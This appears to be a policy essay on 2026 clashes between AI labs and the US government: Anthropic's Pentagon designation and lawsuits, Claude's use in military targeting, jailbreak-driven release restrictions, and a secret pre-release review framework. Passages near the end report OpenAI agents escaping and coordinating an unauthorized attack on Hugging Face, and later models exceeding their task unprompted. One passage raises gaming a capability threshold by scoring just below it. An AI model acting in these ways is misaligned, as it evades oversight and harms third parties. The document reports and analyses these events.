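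| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 law on buying sensitive military technology | A 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains |
| Who can be a risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may "manipulate" a product |
| Bad motive needed | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticizing it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
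| Failure to give earlier notice | Unlawful | Harmless, since Anthropic later had its say and lost |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation stands |

The rulings conflict less than the headlines suggest. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the appeals judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law. Under the newer law, they wrote, a supplier's status "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They accepted that Anthropic couldn't alter a model already in use, but it shapes every new version through training, and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever.

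Judge Lin and the appeals majority disagreed mainly about the government's motive. Lin relied on the posts by Trump and Hegseth, Michael's complaints about the company's statements to the press, and the Pentagon's two years of praise for Claude under the same restrictions. She also noted that the government now conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The appeals majority found that the company's refusal was enough to explain the designation. Lin's account fits the evidence better, because the refusal explains why the Pentagon would change suppliers but not why the president would order the housing finance agency and NASA to stop using Claude.

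Under the majority's reading of the 2018 law, a secretary could designate almost any frontier lab, because they all train new versions of their models and could change how they behave. Anthropic makes this argument in its 13 October petition for a rehearing by the full court, saying the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson had made a similar argument in her dissent. She thought the law covered deliberate subversion and not "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government disliked.

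Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, was among those who urged the full court to take the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November, and the D.C. designation remained in force.

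The government has not behaved as though it fears Anthropic. In April, White House officials and Amodei discussed working together on the company's Mythos model, in talks Anthropic called "productive", and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using the model. Yet in September Michael wrote on X that the Pentagon still considered Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

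### Claude and the Minab school strike

On 28 February, the day after Trump's order, the United States began its air campaign against Iran, and missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, 123 of them children. It attributed the strike to the United States and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime. The Pentagon has not publicly accepted responsibility or published its investigation.

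Claude was still in use because of the phase-out period. *Anthropic CEO Doesn't Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike* (Manson and Chang, 2026) reports that US Central Command ran the campaign with the Maven Smart System, a platform descended from the project that Google's employees had protested. Palantir built the platform, which uses Claude and other AI tools to suggest points of interest and speed up decisions.

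The evidence connecting Claude to the school is incomplete:

- **Claude and the campaign.** Bloomberg and The New York Times (2026) both report that Claude worked with Maven. The Times adds that Claude "does not directly create targets".
- **Maven and the school.** EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation based on people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. They said that military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven recommended it for attack, and that some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much.
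- **Claude and the school.** None of these reports shows that Claude contributed to that particular recommendation.

Other accounts place the error before any AI was involved. One person told the Washington Post, in an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that Palantir told Bloomberg it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that nothing showed its software was at fault. The article's headline goes further than its reporting. Both explanations may be partly right, because a system that ranks targets from bad records will spread their errors faster.

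Amodei told Bloomberg in June that the strike was "a really terrible thing to happen" and that Anthropic didn't know exactly how the military had used its models. He said the strike hadn't violated the company's policies because "a human makes the final decision" and he thought the military had followed that principle. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) points out that he couldn't know whether the military had followed the principle without knowing how it had used the model. However, David Petraeus, a retired general, also believes that a person made the decision.

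Even if he is right about the decision, the human check may have been weak. The command struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That rate alone doesn't rule out careful review, since 125 people working one eight-hour shift could have given each target an hour of review. But Bloomberg reported that no civilian-harm specialists assessed the school site, and linked this partly to staff cuts. It also reported that Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran Project Maven, worries that officers will use the time AI saves to make more decisions rather than better ones.

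Anthropic's restriction on autonomous weapons didn't cover the conduct described in the Minab reports. It applies when nobody makes the final decision, but the reports describe people who decided too quickly or trusted the software too much. Amodei defended the wider use of Claude in the war, saying that policy had to stay with military decision-makers. So Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's use of Claude on thousands of targets while refusing a use that the Pentagon said it didn't want.

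### A costly limit or a supplier's veto

Anthropic's refusal is still the clearest case of a lab accepting a large loss to keep a limit. Hegseth had told the company what he would do, so it knew the likely consequences when it refused. The likely loss was much larger than its $200 million agreement. Anthropic told the court that full enforcement could cost it 50 to 100 percent of its defense-related revenue and "multiple billions of dollars" of its total revenue in 2026. Anthropic made these estimates to win a lawsuit, and the California ruling blocked some of the harm. But more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the dispute, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract moved a government project to a competitor's model.

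The consequences make it less plausible that Anthropic refused the Pentagon for publicity. If refusing were good business, OpenAI and xAI could have done the same, but they signed. Anthropic may gain more than they would from a reputation for caution, because it markets itself on safety, but a company looking for easy publicity had less dangerous options than a public fight with the president.

The other reading is that a company should not have set the limit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argues that the military faces too much uncertainty when a vendor it depends on "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Voters can remove a government whose military decisions they dislike, but they have no such power over Amodei. Amodei himself says that the Pentagon,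 not private companies, makes military decisions. Anthropic had also sought this work, so it is awkward for the company to object to being treated as a military supplier.

The appeal to democracy is a good argument for buying from another company. Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could do this and offered to help it switch. It is a much weaker argument for telling every defense contractor to shun Anthropic. The argument also depends on elected lawmakers having decided what is lawful, which they mostly haven't done for these two uses. Congress hasn't banned warrantless purchases of Americans' data or set rules for autonomous weapons, so "any lawful use" leaves those choices to an appointed secretary, who can change his own department's policy.

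The designation also makes similar limits riskier for other companies. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated" a security threat too. A lab that writes a restriction into its next military contract now knows that the government may blacklist it in response, and that an appeals court has upheld one such blacklisting.

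## Who held back frontier models in 2026

Release decisions allow the most direct comparison between labs and governments, because both judge the same product. Anthropic acted first in 2026, keeping Claude Mythos Preview off the general market in April. In each later dispute over a model that spring and summer, the US government wanted a narrower release than the company did, though the government acted late and mostly in secret.

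### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could exploit flaws in major operating systems and applications by itself. Criminals could use that ability to break into computers almost anywhere, but software makers could use it to find and fix flaws in their products. Anthropic therefore gave the model to about 50 organizations, which used it to look for flaws and patch them. The program, Glasswing, gives defenders a head start until another developer releases a model that hacks equally well.

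Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos Preview for about two months, until it launched Fable 5, which Gizmodo describes as a public version with additional guardrails. Nobody outside the company can quantify the lost sales. Some were only delayed, since customers who couldn't buy Mythos Preview in April could buy Fable 5 in June.

Anthropic may also have given up fewer sales than it seemed by holding back Mythos Preview. When it planned to let another 70 organizations use the model, the White House objected, citing national security and questioning whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government. If Anthropic was that short of computing power, it couldn't have sold the model widely anyway. But two months later it released Fable 5 to what it called hundreds of millions of people, so either it had found more computing power, it had never been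 short, or Fable 5 needs less.

Calling a model too dangerous to sell is also good advertising, and Ackerman's point about frightening forecasts applies here. But the government behaved as if the danger were real. It tried to stop more organizations from getting the model, while its National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly used it.

In that dispute the White House took the more restrictive position. Anthropic wanted about 120 organizations to have access to Mythos Preview, and the White House wanted to keep the number at 50. The government was cautious partly because it was worried about its own share of the computing power.

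### The order against Fable 5

Before launching Fable 5 on 9 June, Anthropic had the US government, UK AISI, private organizations and its own staff try to break the model's safeguards, for thousands of hours in total. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that none of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

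Every safeguard in the industry has narrower jailbreaks, which get a model to give some forbidden help in particular circumstances, as Anthropic had acknowledged at launch. It planned to make jailbreaks either narrow or very hard to find, and to catch the successful ones quickly. To have the records it needed to catch them, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days, a change it says has real downsides with customers.

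The Commerce Department's letter barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June. It covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit for government records, Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic probably had little choice but to turn both models off for everyone, because a company that doesn't know its users' nationalities can't block only foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig drew the same lesson in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, telling developers to consider whether they need to check who their users are.

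On 26 June the government let a limited set of "trusted partners" chosen by its agencies use Mythos 5 again. It didn't publish their names or how it chose them. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 began to return on 1 July. By then Anthropic had added a new safeguard, which CAISI had tested. A safety framework would normally call for a new safeguard and an outside test after somebody finds a flaw, and 18 days is quick. But Anthropic suspects that perfect resistance to jailbreaks isn't possible. If so, the new safeguard made the model harder to misuse but didn't settle how much resistance is enough.

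Anthropic also revealed who had found the flaw. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to want the model withdrawn, although it also builds its own models.

After the order's controls ended, the government still had a say in who could use Mythos 5, and the distinction between Americans and foreigners remained. Anthropic said the government had cleared the model for American organizations, and that the company would coordinate with officials before giving it to its other partners at home and abroad.

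### The legal power and Anthropic's objections

The order is secret, so lawyers have had to guess at its legal basis. According to Just Security, it was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that law, Commerce can send a company a private letter saying that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The rules also cover foreigners living in the United States, because American law treats giving them controlled technology as an export.

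The government had never before applied this power to every foreigner in the world, and according to Protect Democracy nobody had used it to control access to an AI model. If Just Security has identified the right law, the government also had to connect Fable 5 with weapons of mass destruction, a tenuous link when the reported worry was a way of finding software flaws. The order was also a reversal. In May 2025 the same department had announced that it would drop President Biden's AI export rule because it burdened companies and would have "stifled American innovation".

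Anthropic complied but objected to how the government had made its decision. The letter contained no details of the security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the jailbroken model had found a few minor, already known flaws. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 protected almost nobody, because an attacker could quickly switch to another model. But a technique may be able to do more than a demonstration shows. Fable 5 was a public version of a model that Anthropic had judged, two months earlier, too dangerous to sell, so officials could reasonably worry that the method would also work on more serious flaws. Anthropic answered that none of the jailbreaks it had seen gave an attacker any help specific to Mythos. Outsiders can't settle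 the question without the government's evidence.

Anthropic's other main objection is stronger. Every model has narrow jailbreaks, so a government that recalled models for having them would have to recall every model. Officials could have avoided this with a rule that covered only models with exceptional hacking ability, but they announced no rule.

Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". This is consistent with its earlier support for regulation, but a company that had lost its main product for an unknown period would also say this.

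### OpenAI's Sol

OpenAI was next to restrict a release. On 26 June, the day the government partly restored Mythos 5, it confirmed that it would first release its GPT-5.6 series, which includes Sol, only to a limited number of organizations vetted by the federal government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did so under pressure from the administration. Protect Democracy believes the two sides negotiated a private agreement.

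OpenAI had recently asked for more oversight than this, at least on paper. On the day President Trump signed his June order on AI, the company published a strategy paper calling for a binding national safety framework, compulsory testing of the most powerful models by CAISI, independent audits and whistleblower protections, according to The Decoder. Three and a half weeks later, the government was helping to choose OpenAI's customers without any of the public rules the company had proposed.

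The restrictions on Sol probably hurt OpenAI less than the June order hurt Anthropic. OpenAI hadn't released the model, so no one lost a product they were using, and the company had time to negotiate. Stratfor thinks such restrictions could slow American innovation and give Chinese rivals an advantage. Trump had recently refused to sign a stricter order for a similar reason, that it might weaken America's lead.

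### Caution, improvisation or pressure

The government may simply have been worried about hacking. It had already opposed a wider release of Mythos Preview. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department signed agreements in early May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It then restricted models from two competing companies within a single month.

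The details of the Fable 5 order fit this account less well. Commerce barred foreigners from using the model but not Americans, although American criminals could use a jailbreak just as easily. Restricting use by nationality makes sense if officials feared foreign spies. Otherwise, they probably did it because export law was the only power they had available. The government had also helped test Fable 5 before the launch. The testers may well have come from CAISI, which is part of Commerce, and it would have been better for everyone if the department had raised its objection then.

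The dates suggest that officials improvised the policy. On 21 May Trump rejected a draft order that would have required a 90-day review before release, according to The Next Web. On 2 June he signed a voluntary version, and ten days later the Commerce Department forced a model off the market. In the same week, the White House issued a directive to CAISI that Gizmodo described as defanging the unit.

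Axios' *AI+ Government* called the result a "shadow AI policy", in which officials intervene company by company without clear rules. Just Security thought Commerce might be limited to one-off private orders unless the government considered broader rules on AI safety. Officials may still have been sincere, since people who are frightened and unprepared tend to improvise.

The government's hostility toward Anthropic probably affected how officials treated the company more than whether they acted. Some suspect the government was punishing Anthropic, which it had labeled a supply-chain risk over military use, and Just Security mentions this speculation. A senior official spoke of the company's "recklessness," and officials gave Anthropic a ninety-minute deadline but negotiated with OpenAI. However, the government also restricted OpenAI's model, even though OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms.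 Commerce also let Anthropic back within three weeks, with help from its own testers, which it probably wouldn't have done if it had wanted to ruin the company.

On this evidence, the government was genuinely worried and had no plan. Its motive is the least certain part of that judgment, because the officials who could explain it have not published their reasons.

### Executive Order 14409

The order that Trump signed on 2 June was supposed to provide a plan. Its main part, section 3, sets out a process that works like this:

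1. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether its new model qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else gets the model.
4. The developer and the government choose trusted partners, who get the model before the public does.

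Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the government's access comes with conditions on confidentiality, security and nondisclosure. The order gave agencies 60 days to write the framework. In a separate section, Trump ordered a clearinghouse where companies and officials share information about software flaws. The White House launched it as GOLD EAGLE on 14 July, without saying which companies were taking part or on what terms.

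The process covers only hacking. President Biden's revoked order also covered biological weapons and models that copied themselves or evaded human control. Under Trump's order, a model that deceived its developers but was poor at hacking would not qualify for review. The order therefore addresses the concerns raised by Mythos much better than those in the lab heads' extinction warning.

Trump explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes the clause, which denies agencies any authority to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement. Trump had little choice if another article in Just Security is right that courts would have stopped a licensing system with no statute behind it.

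Think tanks on the right and left nevertheless call it licensing. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on 26 June that events had proved the order was a disguised system of preapproval. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary in name only. Reddy writes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the government used the voluntary system to shape the release of two models within weeks. That isn't quite right about Fable 5, because Commerce used export controls before the framework existed. But a company deciding whether to volunteer would naturally think of it.

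A rough calculation shows how strong that threat is. Suppose a company earns R a day from a new model. Waiting for a full review costs it 30R. If it refuses, there is some probability p that the government withdraws the model for 18 days, as it did with Fable 5, which costs 18R plus the damage D from cutting off customers without warning. Volunteering is cheaper only if

30R < p(18R + D).

D has to be worth more than 12 days' revenue if withdrawal is certain, and more than 42 days' revenue if the chance is one half. So the precedent alone might not be reason enough for a company that cared only about lost sales to volunteer. Companies have other reasons, though. A review can run while the company is still preparing its launch, so it may delay sales by much less than 30 days, and the next withdrawal could last longer than 18 days.

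### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time. Officials would not describe its contents or say who had seen it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day they went over it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Nvidia staff also took part (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Companies that were not invited learned nothing about it. One official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

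The NSA took a key role in the testing. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency's deputy director did not name the companies taking part. The NSA is a sensible choice because few other agencies know as much about hacking. But it also breaks into foreign computers, so it has reasons besides safety to want early access to a model that is good at hacking.

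More than two dozen organizations from the left and the right asked the White House to release the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). It was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

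Conner's question about foreign governments matters a good deal to Britain. UK AISI helped test Fable 5 before its launch, but if Washington gets 30 days of exclusive access, the British would have to wait and might get no access at all. Axios couldn't find out whether foreign governments could count as trusted partners, and Britain didn't answer its questions.

Protect Democracy asked for the records under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. In mid-September the government released 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). On 30 October it refused to release anything more from its search, despite what The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes as a September agreement with the nonprofit. The framework was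 still secret in early November, when Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) found no court ruling on the refusal.

The government had to list what it was withholding, and the list is revealing. It has 30 records, with 60 pages in total:

- **The framework** is seven pages long and dated 31 July.
- **A draft executive order** from 24 May, also seven pages, is the only record the government cites on its legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE.
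- **Messages to AI companies**, 28 of them, name the trusted partners who could have a model before its release. The earliest is from 25 June.

So officials were already approving partners five weeks before they finished the document meant to govern such approvals, which supports the view that they were improvising. It also looks odd that the government's search produced nothing on its legal authority later than a draft it wrote nine days before Trump signed the final order.

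The government withheld the framework partly under a national security exemption, saying its release could cause "grave damage". That exemption covers only classified information, so either someone has classified the framework since August or the official who called it unclassified was wrong.

There are good reasons to keep parts of this secret. A public list of trusted partners would tell hackers whom to attack, and a developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it. Protect Democracy says it isn't asking for the classified test or the thresholds. It is harder to see what an enemy would gain from knowing the procedure or the legal basis, and companies that weren't at the August meetings have to guess what the government expects.

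### Company reports and government secrecy

Protect Democracy contrasts this secrecy with the disclosures that followed the attack on Hugging Face in July. The public now knows far more about that attack than about the government's rules for preventing another. About six weeks after it, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on how its agents had escaped and why its safeguards had failed. The same day, METR and Redwood Research published an analysis, based on about 1,300 transcripts, which found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorized message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

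Outsiders can also check Anthropic's long report on Mythos Preview for mistakes, but they can't judge whether the government's seven pages are sensible. The framework may not cover what happened at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents alarmed people by hacking without being asked. The order calls for a test of how well a model can hack, which would miss that behavior.

The companies deserve less credit for openness than this suggests. They choose what to publish, and OpenAI's agreement with the government was private too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have also seen the framework but not released it, although the nondisclosure terms may prevent them from doing so. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people shouldn't have to accept what AI systems produce on faith in an institution. The same standard should apply to companies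 and governments that vouch for a model's safety.

Nor does a government have to be secretive, as UK AISI showed by promptly reporting its own mistake.

### Which side was more cautious

| Model | What the company wanted | What the US government wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, spring | About 120 organizations | About 50 |
| Fable 5, June | General sale with safeguards | No foreign nationals, for 18 days |
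| Mythos 5, from July | Partners at home and abroad | American organizations first |
| GPT-5.6, including Sol, June | A wider first release | Vetted organizations first |

The government was the more restrictive side in all four rows, which counts against the view that labs are always more careful. But the comparison is biased because governments see a model after its developer has decided how to release it. They can object that the release is too wide but are unlikely to object that it is too narrow. Anthropic had already decided not to sell Mythos Preview to the public before the White House objected to 70 more users. Anthropic also paused its general releases in November without being ordered to.

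In February, however, the Pentagon had demanded Claude without Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The two disputes suggest that the administration was cautious about who else could use powerful models but much less cautious about using them itself.

Four decisions are too few to support a general rule, especially since one government made them all within a few months, probably out of the same fear of hacking. The disputes that became public may also be unusual. Developers were releasing new models every few weeks or months, and the news would not have covered a model that officials reviewed and quietly approved, or one that a company decided never to release.

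The decisions also provide almost no evidence about loss of control. The government wanted to keep people from misusing Mythos 5 and Sol. In UK AISI's July test, both models went beyond their task though no user had told them to, so restricting their customers would not have prevented it.
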